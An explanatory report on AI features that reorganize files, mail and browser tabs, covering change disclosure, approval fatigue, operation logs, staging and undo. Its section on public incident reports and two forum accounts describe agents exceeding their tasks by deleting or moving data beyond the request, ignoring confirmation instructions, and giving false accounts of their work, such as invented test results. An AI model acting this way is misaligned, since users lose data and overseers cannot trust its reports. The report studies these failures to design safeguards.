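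Unlike the hospital studies, Lavie and Meyer's experiments varied adaptivity itself. But they tested adaptivity as a whole rather than the effect of moving items, and they measured performance in a simulator, not accidents. Their result gives some support to Shneiderman's argument about emergencies, since the adaptive system worked worst when something unusual happened. Pilots and nuclear control room operators rehearse rare procedures, so a rearranged panel might disrupt them even more than it would a driver facing something new. This is an inference from the driving results, and only an experiment with trained crews could test it.

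In a car, even the time spent searching for a button can be dangerous. In *A Framework for Adapting In-Car Touchscreen Interfaces to Driver Behaviors*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had people tap buttons on a touchscreen while driving a simulator at 30 miles per hour. When drivers also had to do mental arithmetic, they took 20 percent longer to select a button and looked away from the road more often, though for shorter periods. The researchers moved the buttons between conditions so that drivers couldn't learn their positions and always had to search. They did not test a layout that the drivers already knew, so the experiment can't show how much danger a rearrangement adds.

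Hui and colleagues found a delay of 2.6 seconds when a well-known item moved to the top of a menu. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 35 metres in that time. A driver searching the menu would probably glance back at the road, but would still have less attention for it.

Hwang and colleagues also worked with experienced designers of in-car displays, who wanted drivers to be able to predict where things would be and recommended keeping a few controls in fixed places. The researchers therefore propose that the system base its layout on a driver's long-term habits and respond to the situation on the road by making important controls stand out without moving them.

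## When AI rearranges files, mail and other content

An adaptive menu usually moves one or two commands at a time, but a language model can reorganize a whole desktop in one session because it can read the files and group them by subject. In Anthropic's *Organize files by what's in them*, an example for users of the assistant Claude Cowork, Cowork sorts more than 180 scattered desktop items into five folders. The user first grants access to the desktop and can specify a folder structure, or rules for what to keep, archive or delete. Cowork shows its progress and finishes with a summary of what changed.

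### What is different about sorting by meaning

Folders with meaningful names can be easy to search even when they are new. Someone looking for a screenshot will probably try a folder named "Screenshots" first. The telephone directory that Witten and colleagues built had a similar advantage, because its names stayed in alphabetical order. But a name has only one place in the alphabet, while a hotel bill from a conference could belong under "Travel", "Invoices" or "Conferences". If the model files the bill under one of these and the user looks in another, the clear labels don't help.

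People may consider more than one of their own folders correct for the same file. *PaperRouter-Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to file academic papers into a researcher's own folders. In its user study, five research students supplied 20 papers each, and the system returned a ranked list of possible folders for each paper. The students accepted every folder they considered correct and named any that the system had missed. The study did not test whether they could find the papers later.

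A language model's scheme may also differ from one run to the next. A menu that promotes the most recently used commands always looks the same after the same series of clicks, but Google Drive users can select "Try again" to get new suggestions for the same files, according to Google's help page *Let Gemini organize your files*. If someone sorts the spring's receipts in one session and the autumn's in another, receipts for the same project could end up split between "Travel" and "Finance". Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam (2026), who built a health dashboard that a language model keeps regenerating, also treat consistency between versions as a problem to solve, because erratic changes would confuse users.

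Other people and programs may depend on a file's old location. A web link to a cloud document usually keeps working after a move, because it identifies the document itself. A script that opens the March figures by their path in the "Sales" folder fails. Colleagues who know the old folder have the same trouble finding the file as the user, but they never saw a prompt or a summary of the move.

Moving a file can also change who can open it. For example, if the model puts a letter about one employee's salary in the team's shared folder, the whole team might be able to read it. Google's *Organize My Files in Drive now generally available* (2026) notes that Drive asks users to confirm any permission changes that result from moving a batch of files. A user who approves the letter's move could still cause harm, even if they can find the letter immediately.

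AI agents that look things up in a user's folders can be misled too. *Librarian Agents* (2026) reports a test with 435 questions about 49 collections of files. The researchers kept the contents the same and changed only the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Text processed to find the way (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original folders | 55.9% | 3,635 |
| No folder structure | 57.7% | 5,497 |
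| Files shuffled among the folders | 51.7% | 3,612 |

Without folders, the answering agent was about as accurate but processed about 50% more text. With shuffled files, it did no extra searching and got 18 fewer questions right than with the original folders. It seems to have relied on the misleading folders. The accuracy figures have standard errors of 2.6 to 2.9 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A person might also become suspicious sooner than the agent did.

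### What current products move, and whether they ask

Google's file sorting in Drive left beta in June 2026. The user clicks "Suggest file moves", and Google's model Gemini proposes a folder for each loose file, based on the file's content and how the user organizes files. Files move only after the user ticks them and confirms. Before confirming, the user can rename the proposed folders or choose other destinations. If the user rejects a suggestion, Gemini does not suggest that folder for that file again for 30 days.

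After the move, users can undo it with a button in the confirmation message or with a keyboard shortcut. Undoing a move returns the files but leaves the new folders in place, which Google says prevents potential data loss. Someone who tries several schemes and undoes each one may have to delete the empty folders.

Microsoft is adding a similar feature to its OneDrive storage service. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in OneDrive*, users can tell the assistant Copilot how they like to work and ask it to organize their files and folders to match. They can also save a series of steps as a "skill" and reuse it, which might make the results more consistent across sessions. In *Improved capabilities for files with Copilot in OneDrive Web* (2026), a notice to administrators, Microsoft promises that Copilot will require review or confirmation before it moves, renames or deletes files.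 Microsoft began a preview in late August 2026 and planned the general release for late December.

Asking users before reorganizing their content prevents surprises only if they read what they approve. At three seconds per file, checking 180 proposed moves would take nine minutes. A user who skims the list instead approves the moves without learning where the files will be.

Mail assistants tend to ask once and then keep working. Superhuman, which sells an email assistant for Gmail and Outlook, describes it as an agent that "works quietly in the background". The assistant gives each incoming message one of six labels, such as "Respond", "FYI" or "Promotions". It can archive messages with certain labels, which takes them out of the inbox without deleting them. During setup, archiving is on by default for promotions and news, and the user can also turn it on for automated notifications. The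 assistant does not automatically archive messages with the other three labels, or messages from senders and domains the user has written to before.

These exemptions don't cover a first appointment notice from a clinic the user has never written to. If the assistant takes the notice for a promotion, it never reaches the inbox. The user can still find it by searching or in the "Auto Archived" folder, but has to suspect that it exists. Removing the wrong label corrects only that conversation, so to keep the next notice in the inbox, the user has to add the clinic to a "Never archive" list. Superhuman's own mail program also shows the words "Auto Archived" below each conversation that skipped the inbox, which helps only people who come across the message.

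Apple (2026) announced that its Safari browser can group a user's open tabs by topic, then keep adding new tabs to existing topics or creating new topics as the user browses. Apple scheduled the feature for the fall, with macOS 27 and its other new operating systems. MobileSyrup's *Safari gets Siri AI actions and Vertical Tabs with macOS 27.3* (2026) shows that a later update was already in testing by early November.

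Safari's tab sorting is off by default, according to Engadget's *How to organize and group your Safari tabs in macOS 27*. Users can choose "Automatically Create Topics", or "Show Related Tabs" if they want only suggestions. iPhone Life's *How to Automatically Filter Tabs in Safari* explains how to change the setting on a phone, where tapping a topic filters the list of tabs.

| Product | What it moves | When it asks | Record of the change | How to reverse it |
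|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | Loose files, into existing or new folders | Before each batch | Confirmation message | Undo button or shortcut; new folders stay |
| Copilot in OneDrive | Files and folders, on request | Before the change | Not described in Microsoft's two documents | Not described there either |
| Superhuman's email assistant | New mail, out of the inbox | During setup | Label and "Auto Archived" folder | Find the message; exempt the sender |
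| Safari | Open tabs, into topics | When the user turns it on | The topics themselves | Turn off automatic sorting |

The two file products ask about particular changes, while Superhuman and Safari rely on a general permission that the user may have given months earlier. Each later change is silent in the sense used here, unless the user notices a label or a new topic. Automatic tab sorting probably does little harm, because most tabs are easy to reopen. A missed message can do a great deal of harm, but asking the user about every message would defeat the purpose of sorting mail automatically.

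Some features avoid the problem by leaving things where they are. Firefox only suggests a name and more tabs for a group the user has just created, and Mozilla's *How to use AI-enhanced tab groups* explains how to turn the suggestions off. Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* describes a separate view in Gmail, still in beta, that lists priority messages and summarizes topics. The user can hide this view, and the ordinary inbox stays as it was. The separate view resembles the extra toolbar that Gajos and colleagues tested, which copied commands instead of moving them.

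AI Inbox is not fully separate from the ordinary inbox, however, because marking everything as read in AI Inbox also marks those messages as read in the ordinary one. AI Inbox also leaves out archived messages, so if another assistant has wrongly archived the clinic's notice, the user will probably not see it there.

### Finding files that someone else has filed

In *Shared files*, Bergman, Whittaker and Falk asked 275 people to retrieve 860 files that they shared with others. Some files were in the person's own collection, where each recipient files a copy separately, and the rest were in folders that a group used together. People failed to find 13 percent of the files in their own collections and 22 percent of those in group folders. At these rates, someone who looks for 20 shared files a week would fail between two and three times if the files were in their own collection and more than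 four times if they were in group folders.

Who had created the folder made a larger difference. The failure rate in folders that people had created themselves was 65 percent lower than in default folders such as "My Documents" and less than a fifth of the rate in group folders that somebody else had created. Bergman and colleagues suggest that actively organizing files may help people find them again.

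*The scalability of different file-sharing methods* reports a second study, in which 289 people from a very different population looked for 1,557 of their shared files. The failure rate was again about twice as high in group folders as in personal ones. Large collections, multiple versions of a file and a heavy workload all made retrieval worse, especially in group folders. People with large collections and too little time are also the most likely to use automatic sorting, so they may have the most to lose if software-made folders affect retrieval the way a colleague's folders do.

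Neither study proves that the folder's creator caused the difference. Participants looked for files they already had, so the researchers could not assign files to folders at random. Files in group folders may be less familiar to begin with, and colleagues may rename or move them.

*Let's get personal* comes closer to an experiment. It tested an add-on that prompts people to file a cloud document when they try to close it without giving it a name or a folder. Over more than three months, 34 participants looked for documents from their own lists of recent files, before and after they started using the add-on. The prompts doubled the share of documents that people filed themselves, and retrieval was substantially better from folders they had created. Because the study compared the same people before and after, it can't rule out the effect of other changes over those months, but the result fits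 the other two studies.

None of this research tested files moved by a language model. A model might do better than a colleague, because it can imitate the user's existing folders and name new ones plainly. It might do worse at first, because it moves files whose places the user already knew, whereas a colleague's folder was usually unfamiliar from the start. Google lets users rename folders and redirect files before accepting its suggestions, which may preserve part of the benefit of filing things oneself, though probably less if the user accepts every suggestion unread.

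Search makes these problems less serious, but locations still matter because people mostly reach their own files by opening folders and search when they have forgotten where something is. After a silent move, they have no reason to search until they find the file missing from its old folder.

### Public reports of agents mishandling files

The products above mostly restrict what the model can do. More general agents can run commands on the user's computer, often hundreds in one session, and their mistakes can be much worse than a misplaced file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of such agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026, excluding duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

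Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated a way to attack a system. The other 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated effect, so the researchers assessed consequences only for the first 207. Each percentage below also leaves out reports in which the answer was unknown, and rounding takes one total slightly over 100:

| | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| **What the agent did afterwards** | |
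| Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong | 68% |
| Recognized the harm and apologized | 21% |
| Gave a false account of what had happened | 11% |
| **When the user noticed** | |
| Immediately | 83% |
| Later | 10% |
| Not at all | 8% |
| **Whether the user could recover** | |
| Easily | 31% |
| With substantial effort | 29% |
| Only in part, or not at all | 40% |

The false accounts included invented test results and recovery steps. In another case, an agent erased a file and right afterward reported that no problems had occurred. These cases matter for any product whose only record of a reorganization is the agent's own summary, because the summary will leave out any mistake the agent doesn't detect.

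Some of the errors closely resemble tidying gone wrong. In 76 reports, the model pursued a different goal from the user's, for example by deleting files when the user had asked it to archive or rename them. In 50, it understood the task but went too far. One agent that was supposed to delete only the files it had created deleted all of a project's code. In 42 percent of the reports that Zhong and colleagues assessed for consequences, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on.

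Large jobs bring a further risk, because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows long, the software condenses the earlier part and may drop the user's instructions. Zhong and colleagues found this in 28 reports. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from a professional body for accountants, describes what seems to be a similar case. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting Yue's inbox anyway. Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, and later explained that the real one was so large that the agent had lost the instruction. A successful trial on a few files is therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow the same rules across thousands.

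The percentages don't measure how likely an agent is to damage a user's files. People chose to post these reports, presumably because something had gone badly wrong, and nobody counted the sessions that went well. The survey mainly covers coding agents used by software developers, and 205 of the 290 reports came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The 207 cases also include both accidents and deliberately demonstrated attacks. The researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

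The survey also provides little information about files that were merely moved. Its categories of harmful operation are overwriting (44 percent), deletion (39 percent) and leaks of secrets (17 percent). People rarely file a fault report about a document in the wrong folder, and the owner may not miss it for months. This may partly explain the high share of users who noticed at once, since people can't report what they haven't noticed. Zhong and colleagues responded by building a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

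### Two accounts from users

Two posts on the support forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, show how differently such mistakes can end. Both are users' own accounts, and the replies from Cursor's support staff do not establish what the agent did.

In *Critical Data Mismanagement and Accidental 100GB Migration by AI Agent*, a user reports asking an AI agent on May 10, 2026 to back up one business project to OneDrive every 15 minutes. According to the post, the agent instead moved the entire D drive, more than 100 gigabytes, into a folder that OneDrive syncs with the cloud. Tax filings, sales data and dealer records disappeared from their usual paths, and only placeholders for the cloud copies remained on the computer. The user describes significant downtime and conflicts with existing OneDrive settings.

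Support replied that if the agent had moved the files and not deleted them, they were "almost certainly still recoverable", and explained how to download everything again and copy it back to the D drive. The user may not have lost any documents, but the business had still stopped working normally because its people and programs relied on the records being in their old locations.

The other post, *Cursor Agent deleted all personal data on D*, describes a request in early June 2026 to clean up a desktop, which the user had set up on a separate two-terabyte drive. By this account, the agent deleted all the personal files and folders there, which held more than 30 years of files, and left only a few development folders. Windows had no earlier versions to restore. Recovery software found files of the right size, but none of them would open, and the one the user examined contained only zeros.

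Support replied that this usually means the data has been overwritten, and that a professional recovery service was the only real chance left. It advised the user to turn off automatic running of commands and to keep the agent away from folders with personal files, which is hard to do when the task is to tidy those folders.

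## What users should be told, and when

Better disclosure could have helped both of these Cursor users at several points. Software can show a preview before it moves anything, display a notice when it does, leave a marker at the old location, and keep a log that the user can search later. Each prevents a different failure:

| Disclosure | What it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
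| Preview before the change | A move the user would have refused | The user approves it without reading, or reads it and forgets |
| Notice at the time | Surprise and needless searching soon afterwards | The user is away, or has forgotten the notice by the time they need the file |
| Marker at the old location | A fruitless search by anyone who goes there out of habit | The user misses something they had no reason to look for |
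| Searchable log | A file staying lost once someone suspects a move | Nobody suspects a move |

Only the marker appears where people look when they remember the old layout. It also reaches colleagues, who never saw the preview or the notice. A script can't read a note, so it would need a working link at the old path instead. In a menu, a marker could also fill the moved command's old position, so a practised click would land on a pointer to the new location instead of on whichever command had shifted into the gap. This follows from how wrong-target errors arise, but none of the menu experiments tested it.

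Markers left at an item's old location don't help users find items that never had one, such as a clinic's appointment notice that a mail assistant wrongly archives on arrival. A short daily list of the messages that skipped the inbox would be more useful, because the user would see it without first having to suspect that a message was missing.

### Whether people notice a change

Disclosure matters partly because people often don't notice that something has moved, even in plain view. Psychologists call this *change blindness*. *Change Blindness in Proximity-Aware Mobile Interfaces*, by Brock, Quigley and Kristensson, describes an experiment in which people detected 97 percent of sudden changes when nothing interrupted their view, but only 57 percent when there was a visual disruption. They detected 64 percent of gradual changes. In another experiment, which used a grid of icons like a phone's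 home screen, people noticed 93 percent of changes under normal conditions but only 21 percent when the screen changed orientation. They missed more changes when there were more icons.

Brock and colleagues had 16 people watch a map on a tablet while a road, symbol or label faded out. Participants missed 29 percent of the changes when they held the tablet still and 43 percent when they moved it away and back. In a second experiment, 16 other people moved the tablet throughout. They missed 42 percent of sudden changes and 64 percent of gradual ones.

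Unlike people at work, all the participants in these two experiments were looking for changes. When a program rearranges a folder while its window is closed, the user also sees no movement and can only compare the new arrangement with their memory of the old one. But the map items disappeared and reappeared rather than moving elsewhere, so the figures don't show how often people would overlook a moved file.

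Designers often animate a change so that people can follow it. Slow fades are a poor choice for this because, in the tablet experiments, they were harder to notice than sudden changes. An item that slides across the screen may attract more attention because it moves, but the experiments did not test this, or whether people who noticed a change later remembered the new location. Hui and colleagues thought notices might ease the transition after a move but might also distract some users, and they tested neither idea. A marker is a safer choice because it can help people who never noticed the move or have forgotten it.

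### Asking for approval

A request for approval at least interrupts the user and shows them the change. But people who receive too many requests may stop reading them, a problem called *approval fatigue*. In the survey of agents mishandling files, Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent had acted with automatic approval. Some users choose this setting because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

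In 31 reports, the approval prompt did not make clear what the user was approving. In one, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense line of code that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. It also offered to stop asking about that type of edit. The only change was from "hello" to "replaced", which the prompt could have shown in a few words.

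Incident reports show that frequent prompts can lead to the user getting no prompts at all, though they can't show how quickly attention declines as prompts accumulate. An agent can also ask fewer questions without becoming less useful. On 112 routine tasks, agents using the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built needed less input from the user and succeeded 99 percent of the time, as often as before.

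A system can also ask only when its confidence is low. *Say It or Grab It?* tested this with 24 people who wore mixed-reality headsets and controlled three floating panels by voice, by hand and menu, or with both methods. When the system was more than 80 percent confident in its interpretation of a spoken command, it made the change at once and then described it in speech and text. Otherwise it asked a question first. It asked questions for only 10 percent of the 988 commands. When it did not ask, it misinterpreted the person's goal about 4 percent of the time.

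A correct interpretation could still produce the wrong result. One participant asked a panel to follow them while they were moving, and was surprised when it stopped as soon as they stood still. People often had to see a change before they could judge it. After 64 percent of the commands that led to a change, their next command replaced or refined the request. Users can make corrections this way with three panels in view, but nobody can take in the new locations of 400 files at a glance. A preview should therefore show actual files and their destinations, not just a description such as "sort by project".

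Participants rated combined voice and manual control highest, but they always used it last, after practising with each method separately, which may have raised its ratings. They reported spending more time correcting mistakes with voice alone than with manual control. The researchers recommend showing a short history of recent changes, with clear confirmation and an explicit way to undo them.

### Where the record should come from

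A history is useful only if it is accurate. One participant in the headset study complained that the system "says it is doing [the action], but it did not do it". Such a mismatch can be much more serious with files. In the survey by Zhong and colleagues, agents that had done harm often continued as if nothing had gone wrong.

A model writes its summary from the commands it issued and the text it received back, which may not show what happened on the disk. In one of the reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", but that character is also shorthand for the user's home folder, and the agent deleted the folder instead. A summary based on the intended action would have listed one deleted file.

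The record should therefore come from the software that carries out the moves, which is the filesystem for files on the user's computer and the storage service for cloud documents or mail. That software handles the old and new locations directly, whatever the model intended. The agent must also be unable to edit the record. Git, which many programmers use to track versions of their work, does not meet this condition by default because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

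Raw logs are hard to read, though, and a clear but imperfect summary might be better for users who can't follow them. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that avoids this choice. It keeps a full log but shows the user only the net result, which a program finds by replaying the log and comparing the final arrangement with the original. In their example, an agent performs six operations on a folder of three files. It empties one file and writes new contents, deletes a second, gives the first file the second one's name, creates a new folder and moves the old folder into it. The user sees only that the folder has moved, one file is gone and another has changed.

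A summary that lists only net changes still has 400 lines if 400 files moved, unless the software groups them, for example by old and new folder. It can also omit temporary changes in who could open a file. If an agent moves a letter about someone's salary into a shared folder and moves it back ten minutes later, the net change is zero, but a colleague may have read it. The summary should mention any such change in access, and the full log should remain available.

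A log of moves doesn't show why the model chose a particular folder. An explanation generated by the model may help, as long as the software labels it as the model's and takes all names, locations and totals from the log.

Users need to see an accurate record of what changed, even when the model already has one, because the user may be the only one who can recognize that a change is unwanted. Zhong and colleagues tested agents on 11 tasks in which a command had hidden destructive side effects, and the filesystem reported to the agent what each command had changed. The agents detected and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, they treated the changes as consistent with the goal.

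### What existing guidelines ask for

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed 168 recommendations from research and industry into 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners then tested on 20 popular products. Guideline 14, which Microsoft includes in its advice to designers, is to "limit disruptive changes" when a system updates or adapts. For example, one music service changed the recommendations below a selected song but left the list above it alone.

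Guideline 18, "Notify users about changes", concerns new or updated capabilities. An assistant could announce its filing feature once, move hundreds of files every night without further notice, and still comply. Guideline 11 is more useful for silent reorganization because it covers explaining what the system did. It was also among the guidelines that the practitioners most often found products violating.

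None of the three sets a limit that a tester could measure. One practitioner found guideline 14 difficult to assess in a single session. Moving an item may cause trouble only when someone needs it weeks later.

ISO 9241-110 is the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) general standard for interactive systems. Although ISO (2020) states that the current edition does not cover the specifics of artificial intelligence features, the standard's general principles still apply. The draft of that edition, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO, 2019), has sections on consistency, users' expectations, control, and avoiding and recovering from errors. It defines a *use error* as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the user expected or the maker intended. ISO prefers this term to "user error" because it does not imply that the user is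 to blame. Clicking the wrong command after the system has silently moved things fits the definition well.

A less well-known standard, ISO 9241-129, is more relevant. ISO published it as *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* in 2010, and reviewed and confirmed it in 2021. It gives guidance on fitting software to individual users, including through changes the system initiates, and has sections on whether users can control and detect those changes. Its definition covers changes to interaction and the presentation of information, which fits a rearranged menu better than a contract moved to a different folder. The standard also leaves the choice of mechanism to the designer.

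Both standards are voluntary. A buyer can make one binding by writing it into a contract, and national regulations can refer to ISO standards. A buyer who wants notice of every move would have to add a more specific requirement.

### A requirement for one day's reorganization

Such a requirement could have four parts:

- **Before the moves:** The system shows the proposed moves in groups, with examples. It asks separately about any file that more people would be able to open, that another program opens by its path, or that the user has opened in the past week.
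- **Afterwards:** A notice shows how many files left each folder and stays on the screen until the user closes it.
- **In each old folder:** A single marker leads to a list of the files that have moved and their new locations. It remains for 13 months.
- **In the log:** The software that carried out the moves records the time, both locations and any change in access for every file. The user can search the log by file name or old folder, and the model cannot alter it.

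The time limits are judgement calls. Thirteen months allows for files that people need once a year, such as tax records. The studies of Data Mountain found that a familiar layout still helped people after three months, so a marker that lasts only a few weeks would probably disappear too soon.

Suppose an assistant proposes one evening to move 400 files: 260 from the downloads folder, 110 from the desktop and 30 from a team's "Sales" folder. More people would be able to open six of them, a script opens nine by their paths, and the user has opened another 15 that week. The user checks these 30 individually and the other 370 in 12 groups, such as "48 invoices from Downloads to Finance". At ten seconds per file and five per group, this takes

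30 × 10 s + 12 × 5 s = 360 s

or six minutes. Checking all 400 files at three seconds each would take 20 minutes and give the risky ones less attention.

The user refuses the nine moves that would break the script, so the next morning's notice should show 391 moves: 260 from the downloads folder, 110 from the desktop and 21 from "Sales". A model that summarized its original plan might still report 400. Each of the three old folders contains one marker. The marker in "Sales" also helps colleagues, but if a file is now in a private folder, it should list someone to ask instead of the folder's location.

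To find out whether people read the preview, a tester can add a move that nobody would want, such as putting a tax return in the team's folder, and count how many users refuse it. To check the log, the tester compares the recorded moves with complete lists of files from before and after the reorganization. The tester then repeats the reorganization but, without informing the model, makes five of the 391 moves fail and sends one file to the wrong folder. The notice should now show 386 moves, and the log should give the stray file's real location. The system fails the test if the notice still shows 391 moves or the log gives the location the model planned for the file.

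The last check is whether people can find their files. A month after the reorganization, 59 users each look for one moved file, starting from its old folder. If all of them succeed, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 5 percent, because at a rate of 5 percent the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.048. But a system with a true failure rate of 1 percent would fail this test about 45 percent of the time, so a larger trial that allows a few failures would be fairer.

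## How far a reorganization can be undone

A user who can't find their files after a reorganization will probably want to undo it. An undo may have to restore the layout (which folder each file was in), the data (what the files contain and who can open them) and the user's knowledge of where things were. Software can restore the layout exactly if it recorded the old locations. It can restore the data if it kept a copy, but it can't make people forget what they read while they had access. It also can't reset the user's memory, so people who have begun to learn the new locations have to adjust again when the files go back.

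*Reflections on Undo* discusses Abowd and Dix's distinction between undo as a system function and undo as a user's intention to recover a past situation. Users can also pursue that intention in other ways, such as dragging files back by hand. An undo command can therefore run without error and still not give users what they wanted.

### What the user knew

In the disruption model by Hui and colleagues, an item's old location keeps about 3 percent of its influence after five learning steps. If people forget that quickly, undoing a move soon becomes as disruptive as any other move.

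Experiments on visual search suggest that people retain what they learned about an old location after an item moves. In *Here Today, Gone Tomorrow*, Zellin, Conci and colleagues (2013) had 12 people look for a letter T among eleven Ls. Some arrangements were repeated with the T in the same place, and people found it an average of 127 milliseconds faster in these than in new arrangements. The researchers then moved the T within each familiar arrangement. Over 20 repetitions, people gained no reliable advantage at the new location. When the T went back, the old advantage returned at once, at 124 milliseconds. It also returned when the researchers waited until the day after learning to move the T and put it back.

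In *Mission impossible?*, Geyer, Zinchenko and colleagues (2023) tested 94 people. When each target had its own location, moving the targets eliminated the advantage people had gained from learning the arrangements. Even after more than 20 repetitions, that advantage was barely detectable again. People relearned faster when several arrangements shared a target location. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which relearning took 80 repetitions over several days.

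An undo within a few days may therefore cause the user little trouble, because they still know the old locations best. Research on word pairs is consistent with this. In *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*, Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026) had people learn pairs such as "knee" and "bone", then changed some of them, for example to "knee" and "bend". The new word made the old one harder to recall immediately afterwards, but not a day later. People were also more likely to recall the right word when they remembered that the pair had changed. Users who know about both the move and the undo may likewise confuse the two locations less often.

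These experiments used letters and words, not folders, and the visual search advantage was only about a tenth of a second. They also don't show what happens after someone has used a new layout for months. A colleague who joined after the move never knew the old layout, so for them the undo is a reorganization. The system should therefore announce an undo and leave a marker in each folder it takes files from, as it should after the original move.

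### Logs, snapshots and compensation

An *operation log* records each change so that the software can reverse it. For a move, such as "budget.xlsx" going from the desktop to "Finance", the log needs only the two locations. For a deleted or overwritten file, it must also store the earlier contents. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an agent, OpenDev, that keeps such a log. The log covers only changes the agent makes with its own tools, so OpenDev also takes snapshots.

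A *snapshot* records the state of the files at one moment, so the software can restore them without a record of what happened afterwards. But restoring it can also reverse later changes that the user wants to keep. *EvoUndo* (2026) reports a test with 300 tasks, each of which required reversing one change to the software that runs an agent while keeping a later, legitimate one. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time. Restoring a snapshot limited to what the first change had touched succeeded in all 300 tasks when the later change affected a different part of the software, but in only 159 when both changes affected the same part.

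Snapshots can also be incomplete. *AgentRewind* (2026) reports that its recovery system does not restore empty folders, or any file permission except the one that lets a file run as a program. If an agent deleted the empty folders a user had prepared for next year, or changed who could read a salary letter, a rewind would not reverse it.

Effects outside the filesystem, such as sending a message, often cannot be reversed exactly. A *compensating action* makes up for such an effect without erasing it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after an email and paying a fee to cancel a ticket. The idea comes from *sagas*, a database technique from 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a saga as a long transaction split into small ones, each with a single operation that can undo its side effects.

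Zhai and colleagues point out that once an agent has acted, better planning can't remove the burden of compensating for the action. Designers can only change the tools or postpone the steps that are hard to reverse. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that holds back irreversible effects until a task is final. If the task fails, the system drops the effects it hasn't released and compensates for the others where possible. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which software can roll back, from messages and network requests, which it must delay, audit or compensate for. For example, if moving a file to a shared folder notifies the whole team, the system should hold the notification until the user accepts the move.

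### Staging in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues call their Linux filesystem for AI agents YoloFS, and they call its way of holding changes back for the user's approval *staging*. To the agent, YoloFS looks like the ordinary disk, but a move works as follows:

1. The agent moves "budget.xlsx" from the desktop to "Finance". YoloFS records that the new path now refers to the original file and that the old path is empty. It copies nothing, so a large video moves as quickly as a short note.
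2. YoloFS adds the move to a journal. It never deletes entries from the journal during the session.
3. After the command, YoloFS marks the point in the journal as a snapshot and shows the agent what changed. If the agent later rewrites a file that it has already changed, YoloFS keeps the earlier version.
4. If the agent detects a mistake, it can "travel" back to a snapshot. YoloFS reconstructs the earlier arrangement from the journal but keeps the abandoned steps, so the agent can return to them if going back was the mistake.
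5. The user either commits the changes to the real disk or aborts them. The agent can do neither.

If an agent reads a secret, staging can't undo that. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens files outside its project folder, and the user can tell it not to ask about the same location again.

With YoloFS, Anthropic's Claude Code reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In one of the eight, a program meant to check code for errors deleted two files, and the agent identified the deletions as unusual and returned the files to an earlier state. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and asked the user first in the other.

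The agent accepted the damage in three tasks. In one, a script copied a folder of source code to a new location and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. The changes in all three tasks were still staged, so the user could have rejected them before they reached the real disk. But a program stood in for the user in these tests, so they don't show how often people would notice the damage.

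The 112 routine tasks each involved a single operation, such as copying or moving a file. Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 responses from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and its success rate hardly differed (99 and 98 percent). OpenAI's Codex, which first tries commands in a restricted area, succeeded every time and also averaged 0.4 responses, so staging is not the only way to reduce interruptions. None of these tasks was a large reorganization, but speed is unlikely to be a problem, since committing more than 100,000 files added about 3.5 seconds in a separate test.

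The main limitation of staging is that it protects users only until they accept the changes. To undo mistakes found weeks later, the system also needs a log it can use to reverse moves already made on the real disk.

### Which actions count as reversible

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed five classes for the actions of AI agents:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
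|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The old state is on record, the agent or user can restore it, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget the user has approved |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
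| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result, as with disclosure | Never act without authorization |

The same command can belong to different classes. Moving a file between two private folders would be R1 if the system recorded the old location. Moving it to a shared folder changes who can open it, so the move would be at least R3, or R4 if it discloses the file to outsiders.

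Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help label 536 tools that agents can use. Many tools carry hints from their makers, such as whether they only read data or can destroy it. For 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, or about a quarter, the hints implied a different class from the label.

Sufi also rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggested ratings. These matched the labels for 75 tools. Sufi put 67 of the other 73 in a higher class, meaning that their effects were harder to reverse. The check was not independent, because Sufi had helped write the paper and had seen the suggestions. But it does show that the definitions leave room for disagreement, particularly about who might see a change and who can reverse it. A product that calls its changes reversible should therefore state what an undo restores.

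Whether reopening a closed browser tab restores unsaved text depends on the browser and the kind of text field. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed tabs, text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, which allows formatting, was lost in all three. An assistant that tidies a browser by closing tabs could therefore destroy a half-written message, even though the user can reopen the page.

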